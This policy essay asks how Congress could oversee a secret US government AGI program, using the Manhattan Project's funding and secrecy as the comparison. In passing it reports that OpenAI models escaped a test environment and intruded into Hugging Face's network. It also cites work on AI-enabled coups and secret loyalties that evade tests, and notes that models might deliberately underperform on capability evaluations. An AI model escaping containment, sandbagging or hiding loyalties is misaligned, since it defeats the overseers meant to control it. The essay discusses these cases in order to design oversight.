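In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on China, made a similar proposal. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission wanted the executive branch to have money and multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted AI supplies to get a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that makes suppliers fill defense orders first.

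The commission made these recommendations to Congress in a public document and proposed no way of hiding the money. In 1942 the Army kept the bomb's priority rating in line with ordinary war construction to avoid attention, but a DX rating for AI would reveal the project to every supplier. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, objected that the commission was calling for a "militarized race" on "threadbare evidence". Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners, saw a broad desire in both parties to outcompete China.

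*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) is more concerned with secrecy. It draws on a year of work on how to set up and secure a national project, and concludes that doing so would not be easy. It describes all the leading American labs as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has sources inside them. If so, a project that hired from those labs might hide its work from Congress better than from China, much as the Army hid the bomb from Albert Engel better than from Soviet spies.

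The best-known case against such a project is *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They argued that if the United States tried to gain permanent dominance through AI, China would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually with strikes on data centers. They called this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and preferred to rely on it rather than start a race.

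The argument about sabotage depends on rivals being able to see the project. If the United States could hide one, China could not sabotage it until it found out. Even then, China would not know how far the work had got, and might well assume the worst. It might also mistake an ordinary commercial data center for a secret project.

Spencer Ackerman wants the government to take over AI companies to change who controls the technology, not to win a race with China. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues that the public should not leave such a dangerous technology in the hands of "oligarchs". Nationalization would need a public fight in Congress, so it is hard to imagine anyone doing it secretly, but a nationalized company could still classify its research afterwards.

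### Programs that borrow the name

On February 25, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright visited Robert Oppenheimer's old house at Los Alamos and told reporters, "This is Manhattan Project 2," referring to the AI race with China. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project 2 is launched*, he thought the national laboratories would contribute largely by reviving nuclear power.

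In November President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, which the White House also compared to the Manhattan Project. According to BrianFagioli's *Trump Launches Genesis Mission, a Manhattan Project-Level AI Push*, the order combined the Energy Department's supercomputers, scientific data and new AI models into one platform for research in fields such as fusion and biotechnology. The order included classification controls, so parts of the work may be secret. But its aim was to speed up science with AI, which did not require AGI.

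The administration also called the mission the largest marshaling of federal science since Apollo, but Fortune (2025) pointed out that it had cut billions of dollars from research. Tom's Hardware observed that no government AI effort matched those of OpenAI, Google and xAI, and reasonably added the qualification "or at least, any made public".

Congress has mentioned AGI in law only as a subject for study. The defense policy act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior officers and officials by April 2026. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the committee would examine the military implications of AGI. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the committee must meet every quarter, assess where AI is heading and what adversaries are doing, and report to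 Congress by January 31, 2027.

*Trump floats creating an 'AI Force'* (Graham, 2026) reported on September 21, 2026, that Trump had suggested a counterpart to the Space Force, the military branch he created in his first term. Eight days later, Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026) with "Super Intelligence" as the government's preferred term (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order did not start a program to build anything.

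Trump then put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". Despite its name, it is a task force for coordinating federal AI policy. Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

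The new vocabulary could make a real AGI program harder to find, because a budget line for "Super Intelligence" might now pay for anything from office chatbots to an attempt to build AI that surpasses human ability.

By early December 2026, the United States had no publicly known government program to build AGI. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The comparison is still useful, at least for hidden spending, because the numbers show where it fails.

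### The cost then and now

The bomb cost a little over $30 billion in today's money. How hard the spending was to hide depended on the size of the budgets around it, so the converted figure is not much help in judging that.

By the middle of 1944 the project was spending at a rate of $1.2 billion a year. The table compares this with the national totals for 1944 and shows what the same shares would be today. Today's figures are based on a GDP of about $31 trillion, federal spending of about $7 trillion, and the roughly $900 billion that Congress authorized for defense in fiscal 2026.

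| | Total in 1944 | Bomb's share | Same share today |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | $224 billion | 0.5% | $165 billion |
| Federal spending | $91 billion | 1.3% | $90 billion |
| Defense spending | $79 billion | 1.5% | $14 billion |

The answers differ so much because defense took more than a third of GDP in 1944 and takes about 3 percent today. The war had made the Army's budget so large that a project using half a percent of GDP barely showed in it. A secret program using the same share of GDP today would take nearly a fifth of the defense budget. It would also cost more than the two published intelligence budgets combined, which total about $113 billion for fiscal 2026 if Congress gave the national agencies what the president requested.

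The cost of an AGI program depends on how much computing it needs. In late 2025, Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on data centers for government customers, with nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, which works out to a little under $40 billion a gigawatt. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and about the size of the biggest single AI sites that companies were bringing into use in 2026.

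If the Pentagon secretly built one such site over three years, it would spend about $13 billion a year, or 1.5 percent of the defense budget, the same share the bomb took in 1944. On paper, one very large data center would fit into the defense budget about as easily as the bomb did. It would be harder to fit into the intelligence budgets, because it would take more than a tenth of them.

One site might not be enough to get ahead of the companies, though. Early in 2026, Amazon forecast about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, Google's parent Alphabet at least $175 billion, and Meta at least $115 billion. Together, these forecasts equal more than half of the authorized defense budget. Not all of the spending is for AI, and the companies use many of their chips to serve customers, which a secret project would not have to do. But a government that wanted to outspend them would need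 far more money than it could hide under another budget heading.

According to the newsletter Projects of AI, the research group Epoch AI estimated that a national project could carry out a training run by 2027 with 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Epoch assumed spending at the Apollo program's peak share of GDP, or about $240 billion a year, which would be too much to hide in a defense budget of $900 billion.

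### A secret request that reached the newspapers

In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips for the spy agencies (reprinted in the Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, 2026). The request was about 1 percent of the defense budget, not far from the Manhattan Project's share in 1944. Current and former officials told reporters about it before Congress had approved the money.

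The agencies wanted the chips to run the companies' models, not to build AGI. They had not set aside enough money in earlier years for data centers with the power and liquid cooling that Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips need, so the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) could not use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks. While Congress considered the request, the administration was also "reprogramming" $800 million, which means moving money that Congress had already approved from one use to another. Patterson sought something similar in February 1945.

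Reporters learned the amount, the type of chip and some terms of a classified contract between the NSA and the AI company Anthropic, but only general examples of the problems the agencies would work on, such as finding overlooked messages among intercepts. The White House refused to discuss the shortage and complained about leaks.

This leak is some evidence that a chip purchase of this size is hard to keep secret in Washington. Many officials and companies had an interest in the shortage, and editors no longer have an Office of Censorship asking them to avoid a subject. But secret requests that never leaked would remain unknown, so one leak is not enough to estimate how often such requests stay secret.

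### What would show

A large data center is easy to see. Epoch AI tracks the biggest American sites with satellite photographs and building permits, and estimates their power use partly from the cooling equipment outside. Residents notice them too. Prince William County in Virginia has an advisory group on data center rules, and the group's papers on the county website include *America's Superintelligence Project*.

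The government could build on a military base without a county's permission, but the site would still need electricity. A utility usually cannot supply another gigawatt without new lines or power plants, which state regulators often review in public. Generators on the site would also be hard to hide. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a group opposed to pollution from xAI's data center in Memphis, photographed the site from the air. It counted 35 gas turbines, though xAI had applied for permits for only 15, and a thermal camera showed that nearly all 35 were hot.

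Chip orders are easier to hide than buildings. Nvidia has to disclose when a customer provides a tenth or more of its revenue, but a $9 billion order would be less than 5 percent of its revenue for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, which passed $200 billion. An agency could also buy through Amazon or another cloud company, whose orders are so large that a few billion dollars more would attract little notice. Suppliers and rival customers might still hear about such an order, especially during a chip shortage.

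The disappearance of its staff from public view could reveal a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. AI companies already publish little about how they build their best models, so silence would be a weaker clue now. But if a few hundred well-known researchers left their jobs within a few months, their colleagues would notice and reporters would soon start asking about it.

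An AGI project might need to keep far fewer people quiet than the 130,000 who worked on the Manhattan Project at its peak. But keeping them ignorant would be harder than it was at Oak Ridge, because many of the engineers training a model would see what it could do. Some would also have strong opinions about whether the government should be building it in secret.

### Hiding the purpose

An AGI program could be as visible as Hanford and still hide its purpose. In some ways this would be easier than it was for the Army, because AI chips have many other uses. An inspector inside Hanford would have found plutonium reactors, while one inside a secret AI project would find rows of computers much like those in any large data center. Amazon has announced a huge expansion of its classified computing, and almost nobody outside the government can know what will run on it.

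A company could hide the work even more easily by training a secret model on some of the chips it already has. Outsiders could not tell from the electricity bill whether the chips were being used to serve customers or to train a new model. But the work would be harder to secure. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, data centers that host classified work are physically separate from others and follow stricter rules, and companies cannot quickly convert ordinary ones. The project's managers would have to choose between a commercial site, which would hide their purpose from the public, and a dedicated one, which would protect the work better from spies but would take time to build and probably be noticed.

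An AI model's capabilities are even harder to observe from outside, because developers can test them in a locked room. When the Army tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, people saw the flash from many miles away, and officials had to put out a false story about an exploding ammunition dump.

Anthropic's Mythos model is a partial example. In April 2026, Anthropic at first released it to only a small number of government agencies, banks and other firms, reportedly because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The public knew about this ability because the company had disclosed it. If Anthropic and the agencies had agreed to say nothing, outsiders would have had no obvious way of finding out, at least until someone used the model in an attack.

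Officials may also learn what a model can do before the public does. In May the White House canceled the signing of an order that would have formalized sharing models with the government before release. By December the administration had adopted something close to a licensing system. That month, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a new bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. Earlier, in August, Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, described the White House and the companies working together on secret safety measures, while lawmakers attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc". Keeping safety measures from hackers is reasonable, but it also means that most legislators already cannot see some of what the government knows about dangerous models.

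### When companies pay

In the 1940s only the Treasury could pay for Hanford, because no investor would have put that much money into a weapon that might not work. The Army therefore eventually had to ask Congress for funds. AI companies have raised enormous sums from investors and also earn revenue from customers, so a government that wanted AGI could let them build it.

It would then need money only for access. The NSA's contract with Anthropic was to work roughly like this, with the government paying to use a model whose development investors had largely funded. Wiles had authorized the agency to keep using the model even though the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain threat, and officials said the contract would keep the model away from Americans' data. Amazon's $50 billion follows a similar pattern, since the company pays for the data centers and expects to earn the money back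 from agencies later. A committee that checked appropriations would see a bill for computing services, spread over many years.

An agency generally cannot add outside money to its appropriation without Congress's permission, and a separate statute bars it from accepting free services except in emergencies. If officials designed an AGI project and persuaded a company to run it for them as a gift, they would probably break one of these rules.

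Officials have tried before to fund a secret policy with money Congress had not appropriated. In the mid-1980s Congress cut off military aid to the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. White House staff kept them supplied with money from Saudi Arabia, private donors and secret arms sales to Iran. The scandal was serious because the officials were running the operation themselves to get around a ban. A company that builds AGI for its own reasons and then sells it to the NSA is in a much safer legal position, even if the result is almost the same.

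The government can also influence a company without buying much. It can offer contracts, give the company priority for scarce chips or delay a release. In 2025 it acquired about 10 percent of Intel, mostly with grants that Congress had already approved for chip factories. None of this gives officials the control that Groves had over Oak Ridge, but it might be enough to get a company to keep a capability secret.

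Investors would be poor substitutes for Congress in overseeing a secret project. A listed company must publish its capital spending, but only in broad categories, and $13 billion a year for a secret site would be less than 7 percent of the capital spending Amazon forecast for 2026. A privately held company publishes less. Securities law also allows an agency head with the president's authority to direct a company in writing to depart from the usual rules on accurate books in a national security matter. The exemption does not excuse defrauding investors, and the agency must send the House and Senate intelligence committees a summary of its directives every October. Those committees might therefore learn of a secret arrangement involving a company's accounts even if no appropriation had revealed it.

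Most of Congress's other rights to information would help less. The Defense Department must notify Congress before it starts a special access program, but a company's own research is not one, even if a few officers know all about it. The intelligence committees could expect to hear about the NSA's use of a model, though perhaps only after the company had built it.

In December 2026 members of Congress were discussing three bills that would regulate AI companies directly, each through a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Hashim and colleagues considered the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before even internal use, so it could detect an unannounced powerful system. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, and the evaluators would work for the executive branch. If the executive branch were keeping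 the system secret, Congress would still need a way to learn about it from the evaluators.

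## What the wartime precedent implies for overseeing a secret AGI program

A president who wanted to build AGI in secret would have to decide whom in Congress to tell. In 1944, officials told seven leaders about the bomb and relied on them to keep other members from asking questions. Defenders of this approach can argue that it kept the bomb secret and preserved a form of democratic consent, though critics can answer that the seven had no staff, no technical advice and no say over how the country used the weapon.

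### The case for telling a few leaders

The project stayed secret until Hiroshima. Rayburn believed that one of the House leaders had talked to a reporter, but the reporter never printed the story. The small group of legislators who knew about the project could also reasonably claim to speak for Congress, since it included the leaders of both parties, who could have blocked the money.

The realistic alternative to briefing only the leaders of Congress was probably to tell nobody. Officials had paid for the bomb since 1942 without briefing the leaders, and they changed course only when the cost became too large to absorb. If the law had required them to tell all 531 members, they might have tried harder to avoid telling any.

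Rayburn also thought officials had a strong reason to be honest. "If a man dissembles before the House of Representatives, he is ruined," he said, according to Statecraft. But this threat works only if members discover the deception. Nobody was ruined for the War Department's 1944 description of the bomb's funding as a way to speed munitions to the troops.

A few members of Congress might still be able to keep an AGI program secret today. People on Capitol Hill told Edmondson that a member would now rush to the press with such a secret, mostly for the attention. She was less sure, having found that senior members of the intelligence and armed services committees tend to keep things to themselves.

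### What the seven could not do

The leaders had to judge the bomb on the word of the officials building it. They also left few records. Edmondson told Statecraft that they seemed to have worked hard to keep the project out of documents written at the time. This protected the secret but made it hard to check later what Stimson had promised them.

General Marshall had explained how the bomb fitted into the war plans, so the House leaders presumably expected the Army to use it. No account of the briefings describes anyone asking for the leaders' opinion. The Interim Committee, which discussed the bomb's use in 1945, included no sitting legislators.

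Most of the scientists had little influence either. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), four physicists advised the Interim Committee but were not full members and could not bind it. The four supported using the bomb on Japan, but many of their colleagues disagreed. In June a group in Chicago wrote the Franck Report, which argued for demonstrating the bomb first on uninhabited land, and in July Leo Szilard organized a petition to Truman. There is no sign that any of the seven leaders saw either document. A leader with his own scientific adviser might at least have heard that the experts disagreed.

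The defenders are right that the leaders agreed to the funding and the secrecy. It is much harder to argue that they agreed to the bombing of Hiroshima without warning, because there is no evidence that they knew the target or heard about the alternatives.

### Leaks and spies

Counterintelligence agents on the Manhattan Project handled more than 1,500 leaks, about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Some were trivial. In 1943, for example, several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the "devastating energy" in tiny amounts of uranium-235. Investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

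The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, so 1,500 cases amount to about one for every 87 workers. One suspected slip among seven legislators is a much higher rate, but seven people are far too few for a fair comparison. Most workers also had less to give away because they did not know what they were making.

Some of the most damaging leaks came from people the project had trusted with its central secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Theodore Hall, an American physicist there, also passed on information about its design. When Truman told Stalin at Potsdam that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force, Stalin showed little surprise. Soviet intelligence already had a good idea of how the bomb worked, while almost nobody in Congress knew it existed.

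Keeping Congress out did nothing to stop these spies, but telling more members could still have been unsafe, because a leak to Germany or Japan would have caused further harm. Legislators needed to know the bomb's cost, its purpose and the plans for using it, but not its design. In 1943, a leak of even that limited information could have helped Germany. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, the main remaining risk was losing surprise against Japan, which the project's official history lists among its reasons for secrecy. This was a real military concern, but a much weaker reason for not telling the chairmen of the Appropriations Committees.

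The official history also attributes people's silence more to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers than to the threat of punishment. Legislators could have felt the same loyalties.

An AGI program's greatest espionage risk would probably also come from insiders. *Under the Radar*, a 2026 think tank paper from the America First Policy Institute, estimates that foreign nationals make up more than half of the researchers at top AI companies. Nationality is poor evidence of spying, but employees who can use a company's best model pose a larger security risk than a dozen legislators who know only what the model can do.

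### Would a debate have changed the outcome?

Germany would have learned about the bomb from a public debate in 1943 and might have put more effort into its own. It is fairer to compare what happened with a private debate among the members of the two Appropriations Committees.

They would very probably have approved the money. Neither the seven leaders nor the House Deficiencies Subcommittee had objected to the cost.

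Closer supervision might have got Hanford's landowners paid sooner, but it could also have done harm. A committee trying to save money might have canceled one of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge as a duplicate, but the Army ended up running several kinds of plant together to produce enough material for the Hiroshima bomb.

A debate in Congress would have been more likely to matter in the summer of 1945, when the United States was no longer racing Germany. Members could have asked about a warning or a demonstration. They probably would not have stopped the bombing of Hiroshima, since they would have feared being blamed for a bloody invasion, and a Gallup poll that August found that 85 percent of Americans approved of using the bombs. They would have had a better chance of affecting the bombing of Nagasaki. If Wellerstein is right that Truman did not expect the second bomb so soon, a question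 about the schedule could have exposed the misunderstanding.

The Manhattan Project's outcome is a single case, so it is a poor test of whether Congress should have known more. The bomb worked, and the men in charge wanted roughly what most legislators wanted, but Congress could not have counted on either in 1942.

### How AGI differs from the bomb

The Army used the bomb on two days, and Truman could halt the bombing with one order. An AGI system might never have a comparable moment of use, because its developers could start using it for research as soon as they had trained it and keep using it around the clock.

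Much of AI safety policy still focuses on public release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, compares this focus to crash-testing cars, which makes sense when the main danger is to the customer. But a powerful model can cause harm while only its developer has it. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion several days before OpenAI realized that its own system was responsible.

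Outsiders know even less. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), they cannot reliably tell which systems a company uses internally, what those systems can do or whether the company follows its own safety rules. The America First Policy Institute estimates that in early 2026 the companies' internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones. The gap can be longer. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, cites an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level at a leading mathematics competition months before its planned release.

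Whoever controls AGI could also gain power at home. The bomb gave Truman power over other countries, but it was of little use against a political opponent. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a very small group could use advanced AI to seize power even in an established democracy. A president could replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal only to him. Developers could give the systems a secret loyalty that tests fail to detect, or a few officials could keep exclusive access to the best systems for planning, persuasion and hacking.

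Selective law enforcement is a less dramatic abuse but may be a more likely one. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) imagines a government system that combines data from many agencies to find possible crimes, obtain warrants and recommend prosecutions. Officials could use it to target their opponents while sparing their friends. O'Keefe argues that human employees now restrain presidents because they have their own consciences and can go to prison for breaking the law. A president with AGI might need far fewer people than the tens of thousands the bomb project needed.

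Private companies could gain the same kind of power. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that by using its best systems internally, a developer could build up a great deal of power undetected.

Nobody has staged a coup using AI, and Davidson and colleagues may be wrong about how much AI would help. But if they are even partly right, relying on wartime-style briefings becomes much riskier. In 1944, congressional leaders could make a serious mistake by trusting Stimson with too much money. With AGI, the officials giving the briefing might themselves be the danger. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing the best systems among several institutions so that no one group has exclusive access. By that standard, Congress would need to be able to use the system as well as be briefed on it.

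Stimson could also draw on scientists who already worked for the government, such as Bush and Conant, whereas much of the expertise on AGI is in private companies. Congress can therefore seek information from outside the government, an option Truman did not have. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported that the two companies gave House committee staff separate classified briefings in April 2026 on models with advanced hacking abilities. But the companies choose what to disclose, and a secret government contract could forbid them to disclose anything.

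### Congress asks about AI models in 2026

Legislators have already had trouble learning about government decisions on companies' AI models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two models, citing an undisclosed security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models worldwide within hours. The company and the department then negotiated in private for eighteen days before the department lifted the restrictions.

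In August, five Democratic senators asked which officials evaluate models, what standards they apply and which laws they rely on. They wrote in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by the Office of Senator Schiff, that the executive branch must keep Congress "fully apprised" when it uses powers that Congress has delegated. One of the five was Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, which makes him a member of the Gang of Eight. His signature suggests that his membership had not got him satisfactory answers.

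Two days later Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to the Treasury secretary about models that companies had not released. He asked how any new oversight body would deal with them and how well companies protected them from theft, and he requested a staff briefing within 60 days (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). His request was milder than Albert Engel's threat in 1945, but both legislators suspected that something important was happening out of sight.

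The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models that same month. It had not published the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Democrats were still pressing for answers in October, as Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. The administration later withheld key documents from a nonprofit despite an agreement the two had reached after a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

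The administration's defenders said that the framework was still changing and that publishing it could harm national security. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, partly agreed. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026), he said that officials might have good reasons to classify the test itself but had "no good reason to hide how the program works." Patterson made a similar distinction in 1945, when he recommended showing Engel what the Army had spent on roads and housing without telling him what the factories made.

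These disputes concern a policy that Congress knows about. If the executive branch were building AGI in secret, members might not know what to ask, so several proposals would require the executive branch to inform Congress without being asked.

### A cleared committee with technical staff

Senator Thomas went into his briefing without an adviser and had never heard of fission. A committee with cleared scientists could have questioned Bush on the science. It could also have asked why a project that began as a race with Germany kept the same schedule after Germany surrendered.

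O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with cleared technical staff and secure computers, where members could try out the systems they were judging. Congress would control the office and so would not have to rely on experts in the executive branch.

Recent events support that choice. In June 2026, administration officials told the Commerce Department's AI testing center to pause its public reports on models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Officials later asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

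The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy came to promote the program it oversaw, and a committee overseeing a secret AGI program could do the same. O'Keefe's design could reduce this danger by giving the majority and minority parties separate staffs, with shared nonpartisan experts. Congress could also rotate the members and let other committees see the same material. These measures would help little if both parties wanted to win a race with China, as both wanted to beat Germany.

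The staff would also be badly outnumbered. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) notes that agencies have more specialists and mostly control the records that Congress depends on. It suggests that AI tools could make oversight cheaper but cannot substitute for "congressional will". A committee investigating a secret AI program would need to ensure that its own AI tools did not come from that program.

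A committee that can only ask questions has no say over how the government uses an AI system. O'Keefe would have Congress ban the government from using AI for certain sensitive purposes, such as domestic intelligence, until Congress passed a law approving a particular system. He concedes that it is reasonable to worry about trusting a gridlocked and unpopular Congress with such technical decisions, but he thinks automating the executive branch without Congress would be worse. His plan would let agencies develop and test systems without approval, so a secret AGI program could still make a lot of progress before Congress voted.

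Hastings-Woodhouse proposes earlier intervention by a civilian board of technical experts, with powers granted by an act of Congress. A supermajority of the board would have to approve a model before training began, before its final training, and before anyone used it internally. The physicists who advised the Interim Committee had no such power. The board could slow the program while a rival continued, but the delay would probably be worth it if officials could not explain why the next step was safe.

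### Notice triggered by capability or spending

The House leaders first heard about the bomb in February 1944. A rule requiring notice when a secret project's planned cost passed $100 million would have applied in December 1942, when Bush estimated $400 million. A rule requiring notice when a project reached a set technical capability could have applied the same month, since Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction on December 2. Under either rule, the leaders would have learned of the bomb about fourteen months earlier, while the Army could still have changed its plans fairly cheaply.

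For AGI, Hastings-Woodhouse would require technical teams to report at regular intervals, and also whenever a model showed any of a list of dangerous abilities or "effective compute" grew by a set amount. Effective compute measures how much computation goes into a model, adjusted for improvements in efficiency. By her account, OpenAI's safety policy called for new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase.

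Even the strictest of these would not overwhelm a committee with reports. She thinks developers could reach 10,000 times growth over GPT-4 by 2030. That much growth would trigger about thirteen reports if one were due at every doubling, or five if one were due at every sixfold increase.

The America First Policy Institute would have companies disclose any model that matches or beats their best existing one on the government's tests, whether or not they plan to release it. This would cover companies such as Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model. The institute also suggests regular reports, perhaps monthly, on what unreleased models can do and how much computing power they use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* sorts the useful information into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance.

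The institute would send its reports to the National Security Agency, the Treasury and other executive offices. If the president were keeping the program secret, those reports would not help Congress unless they also went to a congressional committee.

Lawmakers have already shown some interest in spending triggers. An intelligence bill listed by Bill Sponsor has a section on guidance about "novel and significant expenditures" that require notice under the CIA Act. A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require large developers to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Its sponsors introduced it on July 23, 2026, and the House sent it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

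Officials could evade a spending rule by splitting a project into smaller contracts or letting a company pay. Developers could avoid a capability rule by not running the relevant test, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a model might deliberately do badly on it. Evading both rules and a fixed reporting date would be harder, because officials would have to hide the money, the computing power and the results. A president could still do that by breaking the law, but anyone who signed a false report would take a personal risk.

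### An inspector general

The wartime auditors had no reason to ask whether Hanford was well run. A cleared inspector general could have examined the land payments and housing costs and told Engel whether the stories of waste were true, without revealing what the plants made.

Inspectors general can demand agency records, issue subpoenas and receive complaints from staff. The last power might have mattered in July 1945, when Szilard's petition was sent up through the Army and apparently never reached Truman. An inspector with a duty to report to Congress could have given the scientists who signed it another way to be heard.

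Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general for an AGI project, like the ones Congress created for Afghanistan's reconstruction and the 2008 bank rescue. She would also protect employees who reasonably believe that speaking up would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. The law that now protects contractors requires a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove about a system nobody fully understands. A separate proposal in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would give inspectors general seven days to tell whistleblowers how to contact the intelligence committees securely.

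Presidents can remove inspectors general, and Trump fired about seventeen in January 2025 without giving Congress the legally required notice. An inspector inside a secret program would be especially easy to silence because the public might not know that the job existed. Congress could instead assign oversight to the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a fifteen-year term and whose head the president cannot fire. Congress would have to guarantee the office access in the law that funds the program, since the office gave up on auditing the CIA for lack of access.

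Few people understand both auditing and advanced AI, so either version would probably have to borrow staff from outside testing groups. Those staff would need clearances and should have no financial interest in the companies they examined.

### Briefings for the vice president

When Roosevelt died, Truman became president knowing less about the bomb than Secretary of State Stettinius, who was next in line under the succession law of the time. A requirement to brief the vice president would have prevented this.

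In 1949 Congress made the vice president a member of the National Security Council, the president's main forum for foreign and military policy. Membership helps keep vice presidents informed, but it does not guarantee that they will hear about every secret program.

Briefing the vice president might not change much, though. Wallace was well informed as vice president and still supported the bomb. A vice president usually owes the job to the president and so is a weak substitute for an independent overseer. A president who distrusted the vice president might give a useless briefing or ignore the rule, and Congress would have trouble enforcing it.

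The case for briefings rests on continuity when the presidency changes hands. Truman had more than three months between his first full briefing and the bombing of Hiroshima. A president who inherited an AGI program might find systems already making decisions on the first day, with only the officials who ran them to explain their purpose. One more briefing would add almost no risk of a leak.

A secret AGI program should keep a written record of what the president has approved, what limits he has set and which questions he has left open. In 1945, American officials had lost track of even the Hyde Park agreement with Churchill. The vice president should be able to read the record without asking the program's managers.

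### Expiry dates

Nobody had to justify the bomb again after Germany surrendered. The project still needed money from Congress, but the Army could ask for more under the same broad headings without explaining that the project's original purpose was gone. If the seven leaders had agreed to the project only until Germany surrendered, Stimson would have had to return in May 1945 and explain why the Army still needed the bomb and against whom it would be used.

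An expiry date would do the same for an AGI program by ending its legal authority unless Congress renewed it. O'Keefe suggests such dates for the riskiest government uses of AI, along with a rule that approval lapses if officials fail to follow the required safeguards.

Congress might miss a deadline through gridlock and shut down something the country needed, perhaps at a terrible time. In 2026, the intelligence agencies of the United States and four allies warned that advanced AI would be capable of large-scale cyberattacks within months. The Bulwark's *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where's Congress?* complained that, only weeks before the warning, the government had deprived the National Security Agency of its "most powerful tool" against such threats.

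A deadline could stop only part of the program. After the date, the law could forbid new training runs and new uses but still fund security, safety research and defensive work that Congress had already approved. That would give members time to debate without leaving a powerful system unguarded.

Congress might also renew the program every time with little thought. By 1945 the Army had spent so much on the bomb that cutting off funding looked absurd, and an AGI program would create the same pressure. Early deadlines would therefore be more useful than late ones, and Congress would have to set them before the program succeeded. A president who already had the kind of system Davidson and colleagues describe might be able to ignore the deadline.
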